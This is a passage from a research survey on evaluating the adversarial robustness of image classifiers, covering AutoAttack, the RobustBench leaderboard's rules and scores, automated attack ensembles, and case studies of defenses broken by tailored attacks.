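### Why four attacks

The attacks often gave very different results on the same network. The table shows the accuracy of six networks under each attack. Besides those already described, it includes an MNIST network by Atzmon and colleagues and a CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues.

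| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
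| Atzmon and colleagues, MNIST | 97.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 95.26% | 90.86% | 90.85% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Any one of the three gradient-based attacks would have been nearly enough to evaluate Mądry and colleagues' network. Someone who used only the cross-entropy loss on Pang and colleagues' network would have reported almost 90% robust accuracy, when its robust accuracy is actually zero. Square Attack did poorly against most CIFAR-10 networks, but it matched or beat every other attack on all nine MNIST networks.

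Croce and Hein summarised this by finding each attack's worst failure, the largest gap on any network between its result and that of the best single attack. The gap was under 12 points for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. FAB did worst on a network by Xiao and colleagues, which it did not fool on any picture. Square Attack did even worse in an additional test with a limit of 0.02, leaving 88.55% accuracy on a network that Auto-PGD with targeted DLR reduced to 0.01%.

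Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. On its own, it gave lower accuracy than the papers had reported for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Using all four attacks raised the count to 48. It also lowered some scores further, because different attacks succeeded on different images. On Wang and Zhang's network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10%, and all four together reduced it to 26.93%.

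Melis, Scionis and colleagues later measured how much each attack adds relative to the computation it uses, testing four newer networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one of the three networks with ordinary adversarial training, the first attack succeeded on 28.6% of the images, and adding targeted DLR raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack then found no further failures, although they accounted for almost four-fifths of the computation. On the fourth network, which had obfuscated gradients, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

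The researchers conclude that the full set of attacks is not worth running on standard robust networks. That is reasonable when the tester already knows that a network's gradients are reliable. But a shared test has to work on defenses that nobody has examined yet, and Square Attack is useful when a defense has an unnoticed gradient problem. The case for including FAB is weaker, at least on these four networks.

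### Defenses that use randomness

Some defenses add randomness, so the same picture can get different labels on different runs. Croce and Hein tested these defenses with a modified AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 runs and uses the untargeted losses. It leaves out FAB, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a little random variation can make the attack fail. Square Attack also averages over 20 runs, which makes each round slower, so it is limited to 1,000 rounds.

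The experiment consisted of nine tests on six networks from three papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven and by more than 25 in three. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.92%, for a network by Grathwohl and colleagues. The reported figures for that paper's networks are estimates, because the paper did not give exact accuracies at the perturbation limits tested.

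The cross-entropy attack had the worst failure on deterministic networks but was the best single attack on randomized defenses. Raising the cross-entropy loss lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, so the altered picture is more likely to fool the network again on the next run. A tester who had dropped this attack after seeing the deterministic results would have lost the most useful one.

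These tests were not fully automatic, because someone had to decide which version of AutoAttack suited each defense. For the networks of Grathwohl and colleagues, Croce and Hein attacked one network using the deterministic version with five restarts, then reused the altered images on two others. This was sensible, but it depended on knowing that randomness had little effect on the first network.

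### How much the comparison proves

AutoAttack applied the same procedure to every deterministic defense, without tuning it for each one, and usually gave a better estimate of robustness than the original evaluation. The researchers who proposed a defense had to choose the attacks for that evaluation, and they had an interest in a high number. Most of the reported figures fell when AutoAttack replaced the attacks they had chosen.

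The experiment does not show how close AutoAttack's figures are to the true robust accuracy. Beating the original evaluations was fairly easy, since some of them were very weak. Croce and Hein also chose the targeted versions of DLR and FAB after comparing them with the untargeted versions on many of the same networks, so the results partly reflect choices based on those networks. Tests on defenses published later are better evidence that the settings work in general.

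Another reason the result may not carry over to later defenses is that the tested defenses were developed before AutoAttack existed, so their developers could not have designed or selected them to do well on it. Once AutoAttack became a standard test, developers could select for high scores on it, which is one more reason to treat it as the minimal test that Croce and Hein proposed. Its code has since gained automatic checks for potential problem cases, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

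### Ensembles built by a program

Experts had picked AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, and other researchers soon tried to automate that work. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) objected that fixed attacks don't take the defense into account. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack (A3), builds a new sequence of attacks for each defense from parts used in earlier adaptive attacks.

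A3 first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, for example by removing a layer or approximating one that blocks the gradient. It tries many combinations of attack, settings and loss on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one combination is left. It adds that attack to its sequence, then searches again using the images on which every attack so far has failed.

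Yao and colleagues tested A3 on 24 defenses. On ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack. On the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's and typically ran twice as fast. Yao and colleagues had helped AutoAttack by adding a way to approximate layers that block the gradient, without which its gradient-based attacks would have failed on some of the defenses. These results suggest that a fixed suite can miss many failures that a program could find by recombining known techniques. A3 still depends on people to supply those techniques, and Yao and colleagues wrote that inventing truly new attacks was beyond fully automated tools at the time.

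Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) introduced AutoAE in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. AutoAE keeps the idea of a fixed suite but has a program choose the attacks. Starting with an empty set, the program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that produce the most new successes per step. As the set grows, fewer pictures are left to fool, so each further attack tends to add less. Liu and colleagues use these diminishing returns to prove that the method reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same candidate attacks and total number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the network and pictures used to build the suite.

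To test whether such a suite works on other defenses, Liu and colleagues built one for each of two kinds of limit on the changes, using older CIFAR-10 networks that ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 highly ranked defenses. The suites did at least as well as existing ensembles on all but one defense, and on 29 they set a new lowest known accuracy. Most of the gains were tiny, though, and for 36 of the 45 defenses AutoAE's figure was within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The differences were larger on ImageNet, at up to 1.44 points, but the largest overall was 3.28 points, on a CIFAR-10 network.

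AutoAE's fixed suites also matched or beat Composite Adversarial Attack on 12 of 13 defenses, even though that earlier method had built a separate sequence of attacks for each defense. Composite Adversarial Attack searches for a good sequence, and each attack in the sequence passes its altered picture to the next.

Liu and colleagues built an AutoAE suite specifically for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defense, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and report that it reduced accuracy to 46.3%. Their general suite had reduced it to 66.53%, and AutoAttack to 66.58%. If the 20-point drop is real, it matters much more than AutoAE's other results, because the leaderboard had greatly overestimated its best network. But the new suite consists of four familiar attacks with 664 steps in total, and the paper doesn't explain why they would find so many failures that similar attacks had missed. The figure needs independent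 confirmation before anyone relies on it.

None of these tools seems to have displaced AutoAttack. In 2025, Melis, Scionis and colleagues still called it the most used evaluation framework, and in 2026, researchers comparing certifiable with adversarially trained networks used it. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, a gain of a few hundredths of a point is probably too small to justify a new test whose scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones. A3 can find much larger weaknesses, but it runs a different test on every defense, so it is better suited to being a second test for defenses that score well on AutoAttack than to running a leaderboard.

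## Observation: what the RobustBench leaderboard records

RobustBench's maintainers keep its scores comparable by accepting only classifiers that meet three conditions set by Croce and colleagues. Each condition is meant to exclude a kind of defense that tends to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

| Condition | What it keeps out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are generally not zero | Defenses that round or encode pixel values, such as thermometer encoding | Gradient-based attacks have no direction to follow, and the ways around this are either weaker or specific to one defense |
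| The same picture always gets the same output | Defenses that use randomness | Averaging over random draws is sometimes not enough, and robust accuracy has a different meaning when the label can vary |
| No optimization loop while classifying | Defenses such as Defense-GAN, which search for a cleaned-up version of each picture | Computing a gradient through the search is very difficult or expensive, so attackers need losses made by hand |

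Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They chose to score fewer defenses reliably rather than open the board to everyone and risk drastically overestimating robustness. They also promised to lift a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the defenses it excludes. In an early RobustBench FAQ, the maintainers wrote that adaptive attacks are very time-consuming and "cannot be standardized", so a benchmark that doesn't use them has to limit which defenses it accepts.

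Developers must also have a public paper and send the maintainers the trained network, although they need not publish it. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who have run AutoAttack but not yet sent the network can get a temporary entry, which the maintainers mark as unverified and may later remove.

### The second column and the reliability flag

Each entry lists two robust accuracies. One comes from AutoAttack alone, and the other is the best known result, meaning the lowest accuracy any attack has produced, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. The maintainers rank entries by the best known result.

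RobustBench also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. If the gradient-based attacks have worked properly, the black-box Square Attack, which runs last, should find almost nothing. The software therefore warns when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

The flag originated with a network by Xiao and colleagues, whose layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero. They had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%, with Square Attack accounting for more than 10 points of the reduction. Because Square Attack picks its squares at random, a second run can succeed on an image where the first failed. Croce and colleagues ran the same attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The true figure may be lower still, since RobustBench also notes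 an adaptive attack that reduced a different network with the same defense to 0.16%.

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

In 2021, the leaderboards contained more than 120 evaluations. The top CIFAR-10 network, by Rebuffi and colleagues, had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known attack. The best entries all used variants of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced, with improvements such as additional training data.

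By April 2026, the CIFAR-10 board on RobustBench listed 98 networks at the usual limit of 8/255. An adversarially trained network published by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024 ranked first, with 73.71% in both columns. The 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with 44.04%.

Much of the progress since 2020 came with more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Among networks trained without extra images, real or synthetic, the best entry from 2020 has 57.14% and the best in April 2026 had 58.09%. Network size also matters, but extra images seem to help even when the design stays the same. The leaderboard lists WideResNet-70-16, a large design, at 57.14% without extra images and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic ones. These two networks come from different papers, so other details of their training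 also differ.

The leaderboard has become less active. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 board had no entries published after 2024. As of September 2025, according to the open-source tracker Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers had last changed the code on 31 March 2025 and had released a new version of the software package that April. The leaderboard doesn't show whether researchers have moved on to language models or whether it has become too expensive to beat a network trained on 300 million images, but either may explain the slowdown.

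### Where the two columns disagree

For 82 of the 98 networks, the best known result is the same as AutoAttack's. This could mean that other attacks failed to do better or that nobody tried any. For twelve others, the developers' own evaluations gave a lower figure than AutoAttack, by at most 0.4 points. The best known results for the remaining four are between 2 and 11 points below AutoAttack's. One of these four is the network of Xiao and colleagues, and the other three are existing robust networks with an added component.

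A similar case appears on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same kind of images in 100 classes. The table compares all four modified networks with the networks they were built on.

| Added component | Board | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known | Without it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
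| MeanSparse, on a network by Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on the network of Rebuffi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, on a network by Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Each component appeared to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but each modified network did worse than the original under the best known attack. Two of the differences are well under a point, so they do not prove that the component does harm, though the apparent improvement is gone. If the maintainers ranked by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead both boards.

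MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal values, which probably also hides part of the gradient. The stronger attack used Auto-PGD but approximated MeanSparse when computing gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used on thermometer encoding two years before AutoAttack. For Stable Neural ODE, an even simpler attack added adversarial images made on the original network, without the new component. These fooled the modified network on many pictures where AutoAttack had failed.

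The reliability flag caught only some of these problems. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard appears to have flagged Stable Neural ODE and Xiao and colleagues' network, but neither MeanSparse entry. The flag depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient-based attacks fail, so it misses a network that resists both kinds of attack without being robust.

### Did overclaiming fall?

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues write in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) that standardized attacks such as AutoAttack have "largely resolved" the problem of inflated robustness estimates for image classifiers. They want a similar standard for language models. No study seems to have tested their judgment by comparing reported with re-measured accuracy before and after 2020.

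A list that Croce and Hein kept alongside AutoAttack's code allows a rough comparison. It gives the reported and re-measured accuracy of 42 CIFAR-10 networks, the latest from November 2020. AutoAttack appeared in March 2020, so papers from April onwards form the later group in the table.

| Papers | Networks | Median reduction | Largest reduction | Reduced by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
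| Up to March 2020 | 31 | 3.92 points | 69.87 points | 9 |
| April to November 2020 | 11 | 0.00 points | 0.01 points | 0 |

The largest reduction was for a network that Jin and Rinard published in the same month as AutoAttack. They reported 71.22%, and AutoAttack measured 1.35%.

Much of the apparent change is circular. For six of the 11 later networks, the reported and re-measured figures agree to the second decimal place, almost certainly because the developers had run AutoAttack themselves. Four others come from one paper, which combined AutoAttack with another attack. The comparison therefore shows that these developers quickly adopted the standard test, but not that their figures were close to the true robust accuracy, because the same test produced both numbers.

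The "best known" column is a slightly better check, since it includes other attacks. Of the 54 networks on the April 2026 board published in 2021 or later, only three (Stable Neural ODE and the two MeanSparse networks) have a best known result more than half a point below AutoAttack's. That is a good record compared with defenses published before AutoAttack, though few of the 54 may have faced a serious adaptive attack.

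Even if claims on the board became more accurate, AutoAttack may not be the only cause. The entry rules exclude many of the defenses that had produced the most inflated claims, so the board would look better than the field as a whole. Developers also choose whether to submit. The 13 lowest entries all date from 2020 or earlier, which could mean that people stopped developing defenses that fail completely. It could equally mean that they ran AutoAttack, saw the result and never submitted the network.

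Most leading developers now use adversarial training. Claims for this method were fairly accurate before AutoAttack existed: the network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points when Croce and Hein re-tested it. Average overclaiming would therefore have fallen as more developers adopted the method, even without a standard test. AutoAttack may have encouraged them to adopt it by showing which defenses worked, but the leaderboard has no comparison group that could separate the effect of the test from the effect of the change in method.

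*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of nine sources that also introduces a testing tool, describes the state of reliable evaluation as "Contested and evolving". It cites Li and colleagues' finding that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. It also cites inflated claims for defenses that clean images with a randomized process, a type of defense that RobustBench's rules exclude. AutoAttack probably made published figures more reliable for deterministic, adversarially trained classifiers, but the leaderboard provides no evidence of whether it did so for the defenses RobustBench excludes.

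### The cost in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench lists each network's accuracy on unaltered images but does not show how much accuracy its developers gave up to make it robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimates this loss for 186 networks on the leaderboard by comparing each with the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

| Test | Networks | Average accuracy on unaltered pictures | Points below best ordinary classifier | Points below similar ordinary network |
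|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each colour value changes by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, total change up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, each colour value changes by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, each colour value changes by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The comparison with similar networks is fairer, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs, but it is still approximate. Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design in only 90 cases and used a related design in another 94. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.47 to 13.96 points and the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 grows slightly to 7.92.

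The averages also include many older networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.65% on unaltered pictures, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. A network by Zhang and colleagues is at the other extreme, classifying only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. It is the only network on that leaderboard with a certified accuracy in its entry, and its robust accuracy lies between the proven 32.24% and the 32.64% measured with AutoAttack.

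Bunzel calls a MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, citing its AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench ranked it second because a stronger attack had already lowered its score to 73.10%. The leaderboard records results from stronger attacks in a separate column, so readers who take their numbers from the AutoAttack column miss them.

### What the leaderboard does not test

The average also doesn't show how robust accuracy differs between classes of picture. Croce and colleagues found that it varied widely and was particularly poor for deer when attackers could change each colour value by up to 8/255. They also found that robust training often made networks worse at recognising pictures unlike those in their training data.

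Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that the 8/255 limit is unrealistically large because even a simple detector can spot almost all the pictures that AutoAttack produces. Other existing attacks did better than AutoAttack against a classifier with such a detector. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and an attacker who knew about one probably would, so near-perfect detection of AutoAttack's pictures is weak evidence of how well the detector would work in practice.

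AutoAttack is also too strong to be useful for comparing ordinary classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, mainly used weaker attacks because AutoAttack left nearly all the networks without robust training below 10% accuracy.

In 2021, Croce and colleagues hoped to add other threat models, such as stickers placed on part of a picture, changes to only a few pixels, and kinds of change that a network had not been trained on. When Bunzel collected his data for 2026, the adversarial leaderboards covered the same four combinations of dataset and limit as in 2021. RobustBench also has boards for common corruptions such as noise or blur, but these measure average accuracy and involve no attacker. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in real-world deployment, because small pixel changes and common corruptions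 may not represent all realistic threats.

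## Case reports: defenses broken by attacks designed for them

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no researchers who proposed defenses in 2017 tested them with adaptive attacks, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the better testing had produced better defenses, they picked thirteen from recent machine-learning conferences. They broke all thirteen, although almost all had been published with an adaptive evaluation.

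Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defenses. Developers had often taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and run it unchanged against their own. When Tramèr and colleagues sent the developers their results, one group did not reply and all the others accepted that the attacks worked.

### Two of the thirteen

k-Winners-Take-All, by Xiao and colleagues, is the defense that led to RobustBench's reliability flag. Its developers deliberately designed it to make the gradient useless. They reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that also had adversarial training, and 13.1% for one without it.

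Tramèr and colleagues first attacked k-Winners-Take-All with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps where its developers had used 40. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They then changed a picture by tiny amounts in a random direction and plotted the network's scores, which stayed flat for a short stretch, jumped, and stayed flat again. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current picture, and a normal PGD step goes far beyond it. So they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the picture. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. Adversarial training alone usually keeps accuracy above 40%, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the network much less robust.

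*The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, tries to detect and reject altered pictures. It adds random noise to a picture and checks how much the network's scores change, on the assumption that noise affects adversarial pictures more than ordinary ones. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at the usual limit.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why it caught them. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network ends up unusually confident in the wrong class. Attacks that look for the smallest change have the opposite problem, because they stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise flips the label back. An attacker who knows this can aim for a picture with neither peculiarity. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary picture $x_t$ from another class and searched for an allowed change that made the network's logits $z$ match:

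$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

The resulting pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and needed more computation caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over random noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary pictures.

No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

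### Defenses that adjust themselves to each picture

An adaptive test-time defense runs an optimization for every picture it classifies, either to clean the picture or to adjust the network. ("Adaptive" here describes the defense, not the attack.) In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10. Most add a component to an existing network, so the table also gives the robust accuracy of that network alone.

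| Defense | Reported | Tailored attack | Network alone | Computing time, compared with the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (Stable Neural ODE) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
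| Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The row for Chen and colleagues uses a smaller limit of 2/255. Its 34.5% comes from a repeat of their test on a retrained network; they claimed about 50% in their paper. Four of the nine defenses (those of Kang, Wu, Hwang, Mao and their colleagues) made the network less robust.

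Kang and colleagues had tested their defense by running AutoAttack on it directly and by replaying adversarial images made against the original network. The replayed images were a poor test because AutoAttack returns an image unaltered when it fails to fool the network. The original network was fairly robust, so most of the replayed images contained no attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD and kept the most damaging version of each image, even if it had not fooled the original network. On the same 1,000 images, the defense's accuracy was 60.9% with AutoAttack's output and 52.2% with the Auto-PGD images.

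Mao and colleagues made the same mistake. They measured a robust accuracy of 67.79% with AutoAttack and 63.83% with a single older attack, but AutoAttack combines four strong attacks and should not be less effective than that one. In both cases the developers misused AutoAttack, which counts failures on the network it attacks and was not meant to supply images for testing another network.

Alfarra and colleagues' defense alters each image to make the network more confident in whatever class it already favours. This almost never changes the label, so the defense cannot add robustness. But it makes the scores nearly flat, which blocks both PGD and Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack meant to work when gradients fail. Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label. Accuracy under this attack was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

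### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image to obscure any adversarial change, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to a classifier. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). The network that led RobustBench in 2021 had 66.56%.

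An attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, but storing all the steps takes too much memory. The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them, but its gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver it relies on. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead attacked a shortened version of the process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The gradient of the shortened process only approximates that of the full one, but it can be computed directly.

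They ran PGD against DiffPure and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The adjoint gradient left 74.38% accuracy, and the gradient of the shortened process left 46.84%. The adjoint gradient therefore accounted for more than a third of DiffPure's apparent robustness. AutoAttack with the shortened-process gradient was weaker than PGD, leaving 63.60%. *ADBM* (2024) describes a later test with the full gradient, which left between 41.0% and 45.8%, depending on how DiffPure removed the noise.

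Lee and Kim also re-tested defenses whose developers had evaluated them with the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues invented to break thermometer encoding. That approximation had since become a standard attack. GDMP fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO from 47.18% to zero. Lee and Kim measured 33.48% for the defense of Yoon and colleagues, close to the 33.7% that a different team measured independently (see the table above).

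*DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why automatic attack frameworks fail on this kind of defense: the gradient vanishes or explodes over many steps, computing it takes too much memory, and the defense is random. Randomness alone does not always defeat AutoAttack, though. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that AutoAttack worked well on some ensembles whose networks take turns at random.

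### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense that doesn't use adversarial training in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks on their network also changed pictures in ways that made sense to people, such as adding features of the target class, and the paper presented this as a side effect of robustness.

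In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the developers' code and attacked it on 100 images from each dataset, repeating every test ten times. In the table, each row marked with a plus sign adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
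| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + pictures made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and then uses only the third-highest score for each class, which hides much of the gradient. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues generated adversarial images on a copy that takes a plain average instead, then tested them on the real defense. With this substitution and averaging over random draws, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. AutoAttack already included Auto-PGD, but someone had to choose the right version of the network to attack.

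A simple check would have revealed the problem earlier. The last layer is retrained so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial version within the limit, and the attack from the defense's original evaluation is run again. A sound attack should find an adversarial version of nearly every picture, but this one succeeded on only 60% of them.

The first version of the attackers' report claimed that the attack reduced accuracy almost to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded the 8/255 limit on changes to the picture. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from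 their corrected version. They now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program.

Fort reported that a stronger version of the defense, which combines all 54 layers, had a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks. This may well be right, since the other team tested a different network. But an accuracy near 20% would be less than half of the 48% that he and Lakshminarayanan had claimed.

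He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a mistake. At a lecture, he showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. If this happens often, an 8/255 change sometimes alters what a picture shows, and the network's new label is then correct. Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence for that. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found recognisable features of the new class in some of their own altered pictures but not in others.

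### Three routes to overfitting

There are at least three ways a defense can do well on a standard attack without being robust. The evidence for one of them, accidental gradient masking, is strong because attackers can remove the suspected cause and check whether the defense still holds. Removing CrossMax from the copy used to make the attack showed that Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust. A defense by Verma and Swami, one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke, passed its output through the function $\log(\exp(y))$. This should return $y$ unchanged, but on a computer it makes the gradient unstable, and removing it broke the defense. k-Winners-Take-All also had an unstable gradient, by design.

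Other well-documented cases involve defenses that train against known attacks or filter them out. The network that used thermometer encoding was trained and tested against the same weak attack. Roth and colleagues' detector relied on peculiarities of existing attacks, and it failed against a new attack that lacked them.

Selection, in which a developer keeps whichever variant of a defense scores best, is only suspected. None of these papers lists the discarded variants, so nobody can tell how often it happens. Croce and colleagues evidently had something like this in mind when they invited adaptive attacks on RobustBench entries to prevent "overadaptation" to AutoAttack. Selection and accidental masking may also occur together, since the variants that score best may be the ones that happen to mask gradients.

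The same worry applies to adaptive attacks that developers run themselves. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a test on held-out data. If the developer changes the defense after seeing the result, the attacker has to study the new version and start again.

Mistakes in the test, not overfitting, inflated some of the figures. These mistakes, replaying unaltered images and using a faulty gradient, would have inflated the score of almost any similar defense.

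### The practical value of the benchmark

Lorenz and colleagues object to the benchmark on the grounds that AutoAttack's images are too easy to detect. They base this on tests with one kind of detector, which measures how strongly each spatial frequency appears in an image, or in the network's internal values, and learns from examples which patterns indicate an attack. They tried it on a CIFAR-10 network with no robust training. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but only 0.33% of its images got past the best detector. For two older attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the shares were 47% and 41%.

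The comparison favours the older attacks, which look for the smallest change that works, while AutoAttack mostly makes changes as large as the limit allows. When Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller limits, AutoAttack still did worse. The larger problem is that no attack tried to evade the detector. Roth and colleagues' detector, which also relied on the traces that particular attacks leave, caught nothing once the attackers took it into account.

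Their point about picture size is harder to dismiss. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, 11% of the pictures altered by AutoAttack passed a detector that saw only the picture, compared with 4.3% at 64 pixels. Results on tiny pictures may therefore be weak evidence about larger ones, but the experiment used undefended networks, so it cannot show whether the ranking of robust networks would change. *Beyond Accuracy* cites both criticisms to explain its preference for weaker attacks, but still calls AutoAttack an important benchmark.

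RobustBench's entry rules would have excluded most of the defenses in these case reports, because DiffPure and Ensemble Everything Everywhere use randomness and most of the nine test-time defenses run an optimization while classifying. Their developers ran AutoAttack themselves and published the results. These cases are evidence against relying on AutoAttack for every kind of defense, but they cast little doubt on the leaderboard's scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks.

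The rules don't keep out every such defense. k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE were both listed on the leaderboard, and outside researchers' attacks lowered their accuracy further than AutoAttack did. Croce, Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may also hold back the development of robust models unnecessarily. Two of them, Croce and Hein, had also worked on RobustBench.

### How often would a tailored attack succeed?

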